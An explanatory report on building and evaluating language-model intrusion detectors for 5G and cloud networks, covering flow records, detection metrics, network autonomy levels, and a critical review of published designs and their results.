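# Using language models to detect and respond to intrusions in 5G and cloud networks: how it is done and how far it can be trusted

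## What intrusion monitoring and zero-touch automation involve

An intrusion detection system is software that watches a network or a computer for signs of attack and raises alerts. Organisations have long relied on people to read those alerts and choose the response. Researchers are now developing language-model monitors, in which a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to interpret and write language, reads network data and decides whether it shows an intrusion. Telecommunications operators, meanwhile, are working towards zero-touch networks, which configure, repair and protect themselves without manual work. In a network that combines the two, a model's decision about some traffic could cut off a customer before any person has reviewed it.

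### One connection through a 5G network

When someone opens a web page on a phone, the phone sends packets of data by radio to a base station. The base station wraps each packet for transport and forwards it to the core, the operator's central set of functions. In 5G, these functions are mostly software on ordinary servers, often in a cloud. Control functions check the subscriber's identity, follow the phone from cell to cell and set up the data session. A gateway called the user plane function unwraps the packets and passes them to the internet. The web page comes back along the same route.

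Equipment all along this path produces telemetry, meaning measurements, logs and messages about its own operation. Base stations count connection attempts and measure signal quality, so their data shows when many devices try to connect at once. The core's control functions log registrations and failed identity checks. The underlying servers report processor load and calls between pieces of software, and an attacker who breaks into the cloud platform may leave traces only there. Traffic is easiest to observe at the user plane function or just beyond it, and flow records often come from there.

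A flow record summarises one connection. Software groups the packets that share the same addresses, ports and protocol, counts them, and writes out a record when the connection ends or a timer expires. An invented record for the web page might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Start time | 14:03:07 |
| Source address and port | 10.45.0.23, port 51544 (the phone) |
| Destination address and port | 203.0.113.80, port 443 |
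| Protocol | TCP |
| Duration | 0.84 seconds |
| Packets sent / received | 12 / 15 |
| Bytes sent / received | 1,830 / 14,210 |

Nothing in this record is suspicious, because port 443 is the usual port for encrypted web traffic and a small request brought back a larger reply. Thousands of records a minute from the same phone, each with one packet sent and none received, would look like a scan or a flood. Encryption hides the content of the page but leaves these counts visible, which is much of the appeal of flow records. But flow records also omit a lot, so an intruder who logs in once with a stolen password produces an ordinary record.

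### Signatures, anomalies and trained classifiers

A signature detector compares traffic with a list of known attack patterns, such as a telltale string of bytes or too many failed logins in a minute. It takes little computing power and its alerts are easy to explain, but it misses any attack for which nobody has written a rule. An anomaly detector builds a model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it. It can
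catch new attacks, but it also raises alerts about unusual, harmless events, such as software updates or a surge in traffic during a football match. In *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025) describe the open-source tools Snort and Suricata as mainly signature-based and a third, Zeek, as capable of anomaly detection. They add that Zeek has fewer ready-made rules and a less active rule-writing community, which often limits its adoption despite its advantage on unknown attacks.

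Trained classifiers learn to tell attacks from harmless traffic using labelled examples. Boosted trees are a common choice. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a record, such as whether the connection lasted less than a tenth of a second or whether any packets came back, and produces a score. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each focused on the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their scores. The method suits tables of numbers and runs fast on ordinary processors, which makes it a natural baseline for methods that need more computing power. However, it needs labelled examples, which are scarce for real networks, and the patterns it learns on one network may not hold on another.

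### Counting a detector's mistakes

A verdict on a flow has four possible outcomes. The counts below are from an invented test of 1,000 flows, of which 100 were attacks.

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector raises no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attack (100 flows) | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives |
| Harmless (900 flows) | 45 false positives | 855 true negatives |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that the detector wrongly flags: 45 / 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks: 90 / (90 + 45), or about 67%. Recall is the share of attacks caught, here 90 / 100, or 90%. F1 combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean:

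F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.667 × 0.90 / (0.667 + 0.90) ≈ 0.77

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. A detector that raised an alert on every flow would have perfect recall but a precision of 10%, and its F1 would be only 0.18. Accuracy penalizes a poor detector much less. The detector in the table is right on 94.5% of flows, but one that never raised an alert would be right on 90%.

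Precision also depends on how common attacks are in the test. Attacks make up a tenth of this test, and if they were rarer, a larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false.

### What a language model adds

Unlike the classifiers described so far, which take numbers in fixed columns, a language model takes text. Its input can combine a server log, the wording of another system's alert, an engineer's note about last night's maintenance, and a flow record that software has written out as text. It can attempt the task with few or no labelled examples, because its training text already contained descriptions of scans, floods and stolen credentials. It can also give reasons in ordinary language, which a boosted tree does not do unaided. Those reasons need some caution because they are further output from the same model, and a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong verdict or fail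 to describe what produced a right one.

Staffing is a major reason for the interest in these abilities. Large organisations watch for attacks from a security operations centre, where junior analysts sort incoming alerts and pass the serious ones to more experienced staff. Habibzadeh and colleagues describe centres that receive more alerts than their analysts can examine and spend 80% of their budget on labour. A model that sorted alerts and explained its sorting would reduce this workload, provided it did not add many false alarms.

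Engineers can fit a general model to this work in several ways. The simplest is to write a prompt, the text the model receives with each request, which contains the instructions and the data to judge. In-context learning adds labelled examples to the prompt, perhaps five attack records and five harmless ones, for the model to follow. It leaves the model's parameters, the internal numbers set by training, unchanged. An engineer can therefore swap the examples in minutes, but the model has to process them again with every request. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on examples of the one task. The prompt may then be shorter, but the engineer needs suitable labelled data and may have to fine-tune the model again when the traffic changes. Some variants take less computation because they adjust only a small part of the model. Prompt design has been the most widely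 used of these techniques in security over the past few years, according to Habibzadeh and colleagues.

Researchers in this field use the term "large language model" for both encoder models such as BERT, which turn a log or traffic record into a list of numbers for a classifier, and generative models such as GPT, which write text. An encoder can detect intrusions well, but it does not write explanations or plan a response. A strong result for one kind of model is no evidence that the other would do as well, so readers need to check which kind a claim is about.

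### Zero-touch networks and the closed loop

Network automation is old, and much of it involves no AI. *Autonomous networks* (Webb and Bushaus, 2024), a report for the industry association TM Forum, distinguishes automation, which follows predefined rules, from autonomy, in which systems make decisions without human input. Both can run as a closed loop, in which the system observes the network, decides on a change, makes it, and observes the result without waiting for a person.

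During an intrusion, the loop might run as follows. Flow records show one phone opening thousands of connections, and the monitor classifies this as an attack. A controller limits the phone's traffic, and new telemetry shows whether the load has fallen and whether other customers have lost service. If an analyst must approve the limit, the loop is open at that point, even if the rest is automatic.

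Loops also differ in speed. In *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), the NGMN Alliance, a group of mobile operators, puts near-real-time control of the radio network at between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. It expects specialised applications with a narrow scope to work within that window, and AI agents, meaning software that can plan and call on other tools, to reason about complex problems outside it. NGMN considers language models central to the agents but still wants conventional controllers beside them wherever speed, stability and verifiable behaviour matter.

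"Handing security to AI" can mean delegating any of three decisions:

- whether the traffic is an attack
- what kind of attack it is
- what to do about it

These correspond roughly to detection, analysis and response, the phases into which Habibzadeh and colleagues divide the work of a security operations centre. An error does much more harm in some phases than in others. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time. Misidentifying the kind of attack can lead to the wrong response, since a flood calls for limiting traffic and a stolen password calls for revoking access. A mistaken action can disconnect innocent users. The NGMN Alliance lists security isolation versus service continuity among the conflicts that agents will face, and proposes that operator-defined policies guide the outcome.

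Security teams already use platforms that respond to alerts without a person in the loop by carrying out predefined playbooks, such as one that isolates a computer. A language model may instead select an action that no one wrote down and checked beforehand.

### Autonomy levels and where operators stand in 2026

TM Forum rates networks on a scale from 0 to 5. The middle column below condenses the definitions that Webb and Bushaus give, and the right-hand column illustrates them with the phone that opens thousands of connections.

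| Level | What the network does for itself | The flooding phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Helps with monitoring; people perform all changing tasks | An engineer spots the flood and blocks the phone |
| 1, assisted | Runs a specific repetitive subtask | A script collects the records; an engineer decides |
| 2, partial | Runs closed loops for specific units, under fixed rules | A fixed rule limits any phone above a set rate |
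| 3, conditional | Senses changes and adjusts itself in certain domains, under programmable policies | The core adapts the limit to conditions; people oversee major decisions |
| 4, high | Makes predictive or closed-loop decisions across domains | Radio and core systems coordinate a response; people handle exceptions |
| 5, full | Runs closed loops across all services and domains, for their whole life | The network handles the attack and adapts its own defences |

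TM Forum regards the step from Level 3 to Level 4 as the large one. At Level 3, machines assist people, who keep oversight, while at Level 4 the system decides. NGMN Alliance describes Level 4 more cautiously, as autonomous handling of faults within limits that people set. It allows for human approval of high-risk steps and makes adoption depend on trust mechanisms such as simulation before action and human override. Even at low levels, a person does not necessarily approve every action. At Level 2, for example, a fixed rule can block a phone with nobody watching.

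Most service providers were at Level 2 or 3 in August 2026, according to the NGMN Alliance. TM Forum is more optimistic. In its March 2026 report, summarised in Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, it describes "significant change" since the second half of 2025, with more operators declaring Level 4 in specific parts of their networks. But in the survey behind the report, which had 125 respondents at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up only slightly from 19% a year earlier, a difference of two or three people in a sample of that size.

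The consultancy Accenture surveyed "a few hundred" telecom executives and found roughly 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1, according to Fierce Network's *Accenture*. Only 22% expected to reach Level 4 by 2030, and 10% Level 5. The 79% is hard to reconcile with Accenture's *The network that thinks for every customer* (2026), which places operators in "the intermediate stages" of the scale. That report, published in August from a survey of 250 executives in January and February, says one in three expect to reach Level 4 or 5 by 2030. It also describes Levels 4 and 5 as "conditional to highly autonomous", terms TM Forum uses for Levels 3 and 4. The executives may not have had TM Forum's scale in mind when they answered.

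The 79% therefore deserves less weight than the figures that agree with each other. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile operators' trade association, found that more than two thirds of operators had not moved past Level 2, as TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence* reports. That fits TM Forum's 21% quite well. A typical operator in 2026 is probably around Level 2 overall, with higher levels in particular functions.

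Much of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing whole networks with single functions. In November 2026 the Malaysian operator DNB and its supplier Ericsson announced a Level 4 validation for managing faults in the radio network. It covers three of the five fault categories in TM Forum's evaluation, according to Tanner's *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management*. TM Forum granted more than 35 validations at its Innovate Asia event that month, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). TelecomTV's *TM Forum accelerates industry momentum towards autonomous networks* (2025) counted 35 certificates the year before. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum has found its own rating tool excessively subjective and is working on improvements.

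The scores for separate functions in Bain's *Is your telco winning the race to autonomous networks* are probably the most useful numbers for intrusion response. Bain, which works with TM Forum, analysed assessments by 45 operators that used the rating tool between 2024 and 2026. Fault management averaged 2.7. Network change management, which covers adjustments to equipment and configuration, averaged 1.9, and Bain found that operators struggled most in this area. The comparison is indirect because none of the categories Bain describes is intrusion response, but blocking a device or rerouting its traffic often means changing a configuration, and operators have automated that kind of work less than finding and handling faults.

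Some operators already use language models in this work. In TM Forum's 2026 survey, almost a third of respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations (*How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*). According to the same article, fully zero-touch operation remains out of reach for most operators because it requires integrated data, mature models, coordination across domains and a willingness to give automated systems real-time control. In *Autonomous networks are one thing* (November 2026), Pearce described operators deploying agents to analyse network data, identify faults and recommend actions, with the longer-term ambition of letting those agents carry out operational decisions without a person.

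## Building a language-model intrusion monitor, step by step

*Large Language Models in Wireless Application Design* (Zhang, Bin Sediq and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design for a language-model monitor in a 5G network. Several later papers cite it. It is a good worked example because it uses a general-purpose model without further training, which makes each choice a builder faces easy to see. The team, from the University of Ottawa and the equipment maker Ericsson, ran its experiments with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which are now several generations old.

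### Four steps from measurements to a verdict

The model runs in the cloud and serves the network's controller. Software around it carries out four steps.

1. Choose the features. The software gives the model a numbered list of all 84 available traffic measurements, and the model returns the numbers of the ten most relevant to intrusion detection. It then grades them as "very important", "kind of important" or "not very important", and the software drops the last group.
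2. Describe the traffic. The software collects the chosen values and puts them into a text template that explains what each one means. For the web page in the earlier example, the result might read: the flow lasted 0.84 seconds, and the device sent 12 packets and received 15.
3. Build the prompt. It has four parts: instructions that define an intrusion and cast the model as a 5G safety monitor, labelled examples, a required answer format (yes for malicious, no for benign), and the description of the traffic.
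4. Extract the decision. The software searches the reply for "yes" or "no" and asks again if it finds neither or both, a fragile method because a wordy reply can contain the wrong one.

Selecting features keeps the prompt short and free of irrelevant numbers. Together, the three models selected only 16 of the 84 features, and their choices overlapped heavily with a list other researchers had compiled by hand for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues take this overlap as a sign that the models already contain domain knowledge, which seems fair, although flow duration and packet counts are obvious candidates. All three models also selected the destination address, which the hand-made list leaves out. This is risky in a laboratory dataset because a few machines may receive all the attack traffic, and the address alone would then be enough to identify it. A person should review the list before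 the monitor uses it.

### Presenting examples to the model

Zhang and colleagues write in-context learning as a formula, in which the model's answer ŷ is

ŷ = argmax over y of P(y | (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), x; Θ)

Here x is the description of the new traffic, y is a possible answer, each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is an example with its correct label, and Θ is the model's parameters, unchanged since the supplier delivered them. The model gives the most probable answer given the examples and the new description. This is an idealised case. Many systems instead draw the answer at random according to the probabilities, so the same flow can get different verdicts on different runs.

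Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of presenting the examples. The illustrative method lists them with their labels. The heuristic method adds questions about them, such as what the malicious ones have in common or what range of flow durations is reasonable, and keeps the model's replies in the prompt. In the interactive method, the model has to predict each example's label. If it is wrong, it must explain the correct label and reflect on the mistake, and these reflections also stay in the prompt.

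The illustrative method requires the fewest resources. The other two make every prompt longer, and the heuristic method also needs an expert to think of good questions.

The extra text helped GPT-3.5 in some conditions and hurt it in others. The test task was to detect a TCP ACK flood, in which an attacker swamps a target with acknowledgement packets. With only two examples the heuristic method did badly, apparently because GPT-3.5 drew false generalisations from them and then relied on those. With more examples, both elaborate methods overtook the plain list. Interactive learning made GPT-3.5 readier to report an intrusion, sometimes on harmless traffic, so its F1 was relatively high while its accuracy slipped. (F1 gives no credit for harmless flows that the detector correctly lets through.)

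Adding more examples eventually made GPT-3.5 perform worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to limited reasoning ability, which they say kept the model from drawing valid conclusions from a long list. They did not test that explanation, and a long prompt might hurt performance in other ways, such as by making the most relevant example harder to pick out. GPT-4 showed no such decline and scored nearly the same with all three methods. They therefore recommend giving a strong model the plain list and reserving the other methods for weaker models.

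Small models can fail altogether at classifying traffic from examples. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2026), in *Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?*, gave the open model Mistral 7B one benign and one malicious example, then asked it to classify 300 flows from a 5G test network. It labelled all of them malicious, including 118 that were benign. Without the examples, it had correctly labelled 89 of those 118 as benign. It also took about ten seconds per flow on an ordinary processor.

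### What the 95% result rests on

Given ten labelled flows as examples, GPT-4 scored over 95% in both accuracy and F1 across different types of attack. Zhang and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about 90% over GPT-4 without examples. The figure is almost certainly relative, since a rise of 90 percentage points would mean that GPT-4 started at around 5%, far worse than guessing. A relative improvement of 90% would mean it started near 50%, about what guessing would score on an even mix of normal and attack traffic, so almost all of the detector's skill would have come from the ten examples.

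They also trained a convolutional network, a type of neural network that learns local patterns in its input, on varying amounts of data. Its scores rose with the number of training samples, but GPT-4 did as well or better with far less data. Networks of the same general type can do better than this one did. In *DTL-IDS*, Farzaneh, Shahriar and colleagues, who built the dataset, reached 98% accuracy with one, using a balanced set of two million flows. GPT-4's advantage is that it needs few labels, so an operator with ten labelled flows has a much better reason to use it than one with a million.

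Attacks are easier to detect in this dataset than they would be on a working network. Farzaneh and colleagues recorded it on a laboratory 5G network, where scripts produced the harmless traffic by visiting popular websites and copying files. The attacks were nine kinds of flood, all generated with one tool and recorded in two-minute captures. Floods change packet counts and rates sharply, so they are among the easiest attacks to see in a flow record. The data holds about 4.8 million attack flows and just under a million harmless ones, whereas harmless traffic normally dominates on a working network. A detector's score on this data is therefore a poor guide to how many of its alerts would be real in service.

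Zhang and colleagues did not test quieter attacks, such as a login with a stolen password, or use live traffic. They briefly name hallucination (fluent but false output), random output and adversarial prompts as risks, and suggest that output formatting and in-context learning can reduce them. No experiment in the paper measures hallucination or random output. A fixed format makes an answer easier for software to read, but the answer can still be wrong or change when the same query is repeated.

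### Training the model instead of prompting it

An operator with plenty of labelled data can fine-tune a model instead. A model small enough to run on the operator's own hardware may then work well enough, so telemetry doesn't have to leave the network.

Sudasinghe, Liyanage and Pussewalage (2026), in *Lightweight LLMs for Network Attack Detection in IoT Networks*, fine-tuned language models to sort traffic from smart devices into 24 classes, 23 kinds of attack plus benign. They used QLoRA, which reduces the computing resources needed by keeping the original parameters frozen in compressed form and training a small set of additional ones. For their best model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, the trainable parameters were 0.19% of the total. Its F1 was 0.71, level with a conventional tree-based classifier that ran thousands of times faster. Larger models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

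LLaMA-3.2-1B recognised several kinds of flood attack perfectly, but it labelled 52 of 100 benign flows as attacks, a serious weakness that the average doesn't show. If it were the only detector on a network, analysts would get far too many false alarms to handle.

Sudasinghe and colleagues also left ten attack types out of the fine-tuning. For each new flow, software found the three most similar labelled flows in a store and added them to the prompt, a technique called retrieval. Accuracy on these types was 43%, where chance would give about 10%. The store contained 700 labelled examples of each type, so their description of this as zero-shot detection of unseen attacks overstates the result. The result is still useful because it shows that an operator can add an attack type without retraining the model, provided someone has already found and labelled that attack.

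Encoder models, which classify text but do not write it, reach much higher scores on some public data. In *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models*, Biswas, Hasan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa to separate benign traffic, floods and web attacks. The models' average F1 scores across the three classes were 0.97 and 0.99 respectively. The researchers then estimated how much each part of the input contributed to each verdict. RoBERTa relied mainly on the destination port to classify traffic as benign, while DeBERTa drew on a wider range of evidence. The researchers acknowledge that RoBERTa's reliance on the port may reflect a pattern in the dataset rather than a property of harmless traffic. An attacker can also choose the port. This check is worth running on any model with a near-perfect score, because it is easier than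 dealing with the problem after deployment.

Two other designs from 2026 change what the model reads:

- *A Protocol-Language Model for Network Intrusion (Without Deep Packet Inspection)* (2026) describes a model that learns from sequences of packets instead of prose. It first learns to predict the next packet in benign flows, so that an odd flow gets a low probability, and then trains on about two million labelled flows. It never needs the packets' contents, so encryption matters less. However, a model raised on packets alone cannot explain its verdict in words.
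- *Next-generation cyberattack detection with large language models* (2026) covers server logs, which are text to begin with. A model with half a billion parameters, trained to imitate one six times its size, gets through 500 log lines in 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a single graphics card. The paper puts the cost at $10 to $50 a day for an organisation's logs.

### Putting a cheap filter in front

Most traffic is ordinary, so running a large language model on all of it wastes computation. *6G-XSec* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) therefore places a small anomaly detector ahead of the language model. The system watches the control messages that phones and base stations exchange, including the temporary identities and encryption settings in use. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. It is trained only on normal traffic, so it makes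 larger errors when rebuilding unusual sequences. When the error passes a threshold, the sequence goes to the language model, which classifies it as normal or an attack, lists the most likely attack types and generates an explanation.

This arrangement is useful because it saves money and produces two assessments that software can compare. Wen and colleagues call in a person when the two contradict each other.

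On a test network, the autoencoder flagged every sequence from five kinds of attack. It also flagged about 7% of benign sequences, even though the researchers had set the threshold so that only 1% of the training data would exceed it. They blame unusual message orders and radio interference, which made phones resend messages. They had only a little over 100 benign sessions, and a busy network would presumably produce many more unusual but benign sequences. Most of what the language model received would then be false alarms, though it would still process far fewer sequences than if it read everything, and any attack the autoencoder missed would never reach it.

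For the second stage, Wen and colleagues tried five models with no examples in the prompt. GPT-4o identified four of the five attacks. Gemini, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet each identified three, and Copilot identified one. All five models correctly classified the two benign sequences. The hardest attack uses messages that comply with the standard to trick a phone into revealing its identity, and only Claude 3 Sonnet caught it. One trace per attack is too few to rank the models, but the results suggest that a general model can make sense of cellular messages.

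A year later the same group extended the idea from explanation to response in *MobiLLM* (Wen, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). Their system uses three agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first examines an alert against other network data, the second matches it to an entry in MITRE FiGHT, a public catalogue of attacks on mobile networks, and the third plans a response from a short list of functions that people wrote in advance. The correct catalogue entry was among the top three in 94% of runs and came first in 72%, but the system made the right function calls only 64% of the time. It repeatedly failed to stop one attack that exposes a subscriber's permanent identity, because it planned to switch on a protection that takes effect only after the vulnerable moment has passed. Although the paper's abstract describes the framework as fully automated, a person must approve each configuration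 change, and the 64% success rate is a good reason to keep that requirement.

*ExAI5G* (Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven, 2026) leaves even less to the language model. A separate neural network detects the attack, and a second procedure condenses its behaviour into 16 logical rules that match it 99.7% of the time. The language model only puts the reasoning into words, so a bad explanation can still mislead an analyst but cannot change the neural network's verdict.

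### A detector inside the radio controller

An open radio access network splits the base station into parts with published interfaces, so an operator can mix suppliers and add its own software. One part is a controller that runs small applications in near real time. Moore, Abdalla and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated LLM-Based Intrusion Detection with Secure Slicing xApp*, built a monitor from three such applications. One collects traffic counts, one prompts a language model for a single word, "Malicious" or "Legitimate", and one moves an offending device to a network slice with no capacity. The sequence took about 240 milliseconds on average, which shows that a language model can work at this speed if the question is narrow and the answer is short.

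Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the open model Gemma 2 from 87% to 99%. GPT-4 scored 100% without fine-tuning, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama scored 70%. The high scores are not strong evidence of skill at detection, because the prompt states the limit (312 packets for one device and 624 for two). The model only has to compare two numbers, which one line of ordinary code does without error. Moore and colleagues report that their system caught a flood more than 90 seconds sooner than a fixed threshold did. But the threshold method waited for several reports to avoid false alarms, while the language model acted on one, so the difference is probably due more to the waiting than to the model. The experiment, which had three devices and one kind of attack, is good evidence that the components can run together in a working radio network, which the Ottawa and Ericsson team had not attempted.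 It provides little evidence that the language model improves detection.

### Models that write rules or look them up

A language model can also write rules for a conventional detector, which keeps the model itself out of the traffic path. *RuleAutoPilot* (Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) starts from a recording of malware's network traffic. Software removes familiar background flows, and the model writes candidate rules for Suricata. Each rule must load, trigger on the malware recording, and not trigger on harmless recordings. A rule that fails goes back to the model with the reason, up to three times.

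With the open model gpt-oss-120b, the checks raised F1 from 0.44 to 0.54 across 1,296 malware recordings. F1 here measures agreement with a respected set of community-written rules, so a generated rule that caught something those rules missed would count as a mistake. The share of harmless recordings that triggered an alert fell from 0.128% to 0.006%, almost entirely because of the third check.

Rehman and colleagues also asked how much of the quality comes from the model and how much from the software around it. On a subset of 200 recordings they got these F1 scores:

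| Model | In RuleAutoPilot | In general-purpose coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.524 | 0.416 and 0.400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.656 | 0.623 |

RuleAutoPilot's developers stress the value of their software, but its lead over the coding agent shrinks from about 0.11 to 0.03 with the stronger model. Its remaining advantage is mostly lower cost, since it used 40 times fewer tokens (the units of text that suppliers bill for) than the coding agent with the same Claude model. On another subset, RuleAutoPilot also scored higher with GPT-5.5 (0.70) than with gpt-oss-120b (0.56).

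Replaying the rules matters because valid syntax doesn't show that a rule works. In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists reviewed model-written rules that the system had checked would load but had not run on traffic. They found the rules only partly fit to deploy, with too little specificity and faulty logic in 12% of cases, and saw the models as drafting aids. Models with 4 billion parameters or fewer were largely useless for the task.

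*SERA-IDS* (Islam and Dina, October 2026) keeps the rules in a library for the language model itself to consult. To build it, Islam and Dina had Llama 3.1 classify 50,000 labelled flows from each of two datasets. Whenever the model misclassified a flow, they had it write a rule that described the behaviour, set numerical conditions and named the correct class. A scoring step set aside poorly supported rules, leaving libraries of about 7,300 and 10,700 rules. For each new flow, software retrieves up to five rules, each pointing to a different class, checks which conditions the flow meets, and passes all this to the model, which classifies the flow.

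The effect was large. F1, averaged over the classes, rose as follows:

| Model | First dataset, without and with the library | Second dataset, without and with the library |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 12% → 86% | 4% → 84% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 9% → 70% | 6% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 8% → 84% | 2% → 83% |

A library built from one model's mistakes thus helped two other models without fine-tuning. Both approaches still need labelled data. Ten examples were enough for GPT-4 in the 2024 framework, and SERA-IDS used 50,000 per dataset. Islam and Dina have not yet tested the system on attacks missing from the library, or examined what happens if someone tampers with it. They also chose which rules to admit using signals from a synthetic substitute for outside threat intelligence.

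### Choosing a design

The designs differ most in how often they call on the language model.

| Design | Language models tested | When the model runs | Main attraction | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B | Every flow | Needs very few labels | Scripted attacks; Mistral 7B failed |
| Fine-tuned model | LLaMA-3.2-1B, RoBERTa, DeBERTa | Every flow | Short prompt, local hardware | Possible reliance on quirks of the dataset |
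| Filter, then language model | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and others | Unusual traffic only | Fewer calls and a second opinion | Five attack types on a test network |
| Detector in the radio controller | Gemma 2 | Every device report | Isolates a device in about 240 ms | One flood, with the limit in the prompt |
| Rule writing | gpt-oss-120b, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 | Once per new threat | Fast rules that people can read | Malware for Windows computers, not attacks on 5G |
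| Rule retrieval | Llama 3.1, Phi-4, Qwen2.5 | Every flow | New knowledge without retraining | No attacks from outside the library |

Sending every flow to a language model is hard to justify on speed alone. With SERA-IDS, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 took just under 0.4 seconds per flow, and Phi-4 took more than three seconds. At 0.4 seconds per flow, one copy of the model handles 150 flows a minute, while a single phone in a flood can produce thousands. Islam and Dina suggest placing SERA-IDS behind a lightweight detector, as Wen and colleagues did with their own system in 2024. That looks like the sounder starting point for a new system in late 2026, perhaps with a stronger model writing rules offline for the threats it identifies. The detector then needs the most careful testing, because the language model never receives the attacks that the detector misses.

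## Turning traffic into text, and text into a decision

The monitors described so far that show traffic to a language model also rely on two pieces of ordinary software. One converts each flow record to text, a step called serialization. The other turns the model's reply into a verdict. Either can change the result even when the traffic and the model stay the same, so the final accuracy alone cannot show whether errors come from this software or from the model's poor judgement.

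### One flow, three ways

Here is the web page connection from the first example again, in three common formats.

| Format | Text that the model receives |
|---|---|
| Sentence | The TCP connection to port 443 lasted 0.84 seconds. The device sent 12 packets (1,830 bytes) and received 15 packets (14,210 bytes). |
| Name=value pairs | `proto=TCP dst_port=443 duration_ms=840 pkts_sent=12 pkts_recv=15 bytes_sent=1830 bytes_recv=14210` |
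| JSON | `{"proto":"TCP","dst_port":443,"duration_s":0.84,"sent":{"packets":12,"bytes":1830},"received":{"packets":15,"bytes":14210}}` |

All three state the same facts, but the model receives them as tokens rather than as numbers in columns. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a few digits or a punctuation mark. Depending on the model, 14210 might be split into "142" and "10" or into five separate digits, and the comma in "14,210" changes the split again. JSON, a standard format for passing data between programs, adds brackets and quotation marks, which also take up tokens. The engineer also chooses the field order, the rounding and the units. The middle row, for instance, gives the duration in milliseconds.

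*TabSHAP* (2026) describes fine-tuning on table rows written as name and value pairs, with numbers cut to integers so that the tokenizer splits them into fewer tokens. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) reports that using one, four or eight decimal places made no difference to a model's scores, so rounding may matter less than expected. That finding needs care when applied to network data, because rounding to one decimal place turns a flow of 4 milliseconds into 0.0 seconds, and very short flows are typical of a scan.

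### Warning flags and a tuned threshold

Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Words*, tested how well language models can detect attacks without training for the task when the traffic is translated well into text. They ran open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labelled flows that includes harmless traffic and several families of attack. Their method has four steps.

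1. Write a short description of the flow, with rounded values for duration, packet rate, the ratio of bytes sent to bytes received and several timing fields, plus the protocol, service and connection state.
2. Put warning flags at the top. Fixed rules compute six of them, for lopsided traffic, high packet rates, short bursts, odd connection timing, odd time-to-live values (a counter that limits how far a packet can travel) and rare services or states.
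3. Force the model to reply with one JSON object that holds a verdict and a probability of attack between 0 and 1.
4. On a small set of labelled flows, find the probability threshold that gives the best F1, then keep it for the test.

The flags are simple. The one for lopsided traffic, for example, fires if (bytes sent + 1) / (bytes received + 1) exceeds a limit, or if the same ratio for packets does. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. The web page above has a byte ratio of 1,831 / 14,211, or about 0.13, while a single 60-byte probe that gets no answer has a byte ratio of 61.

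The main runs came out as follows. F1 here is for the attack class.

| Model and prompt | Flows tested | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, bare prompt | not stated | 0.46 | – | – | – |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, instructions | not stated | 0.46 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instructions and flags | 200 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B, examples, flags, tuned threshold | 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
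| Qwen2.5 7B, flags, no tuned threshold | 2,000 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Qwen, tuned threshold | 1,700 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

Bare prompts often produced the same answer for every flow, and this is visible in the scores. The top two rows have identical accuracy (0.455) and identical macro-F1 (0.313), the average of the F1 scores for attacks and harmless traffic. A detector that always gives one answer and is right 45.5% of the time gets an F1 of 2 × 0.455 / 1.455 = 0.625 on that class and zero on the other, for an average of 0.313. Readers can run the same check on other papers in this field. Mistral 7B's accuracy with a bare prompt was 0.09, which fits a constant answer only if 91% of its sample belonged to the other class, so the samples were evidently not all balanced.

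With instructions and flags, Qwen2.5 7B reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on 200 flows. It caught 87 of 102 attacks and raised false alarms on 28 of 98 harmless flows. Its performance fell sharply on 2,000 flows. Judging from the scores in that run, about 55% of the flows were attacks, so labeling every flow an attack would have been more accurate than the model.

Tuning the threshold to about 0.15 raised F1 from 0.43 to 0.69 by making the monitor flag nearly every flow. It caught all 849 attacks but also flagged 750 of 851 harmless flows, or 88%. Flagging every flow in that test would have scored an F1 of 0.67. When attacks make up half the sample, a detector can get a fairly high F1 by labeling everything an attack, and tuning a weak detector for F1 tends to push it that way.

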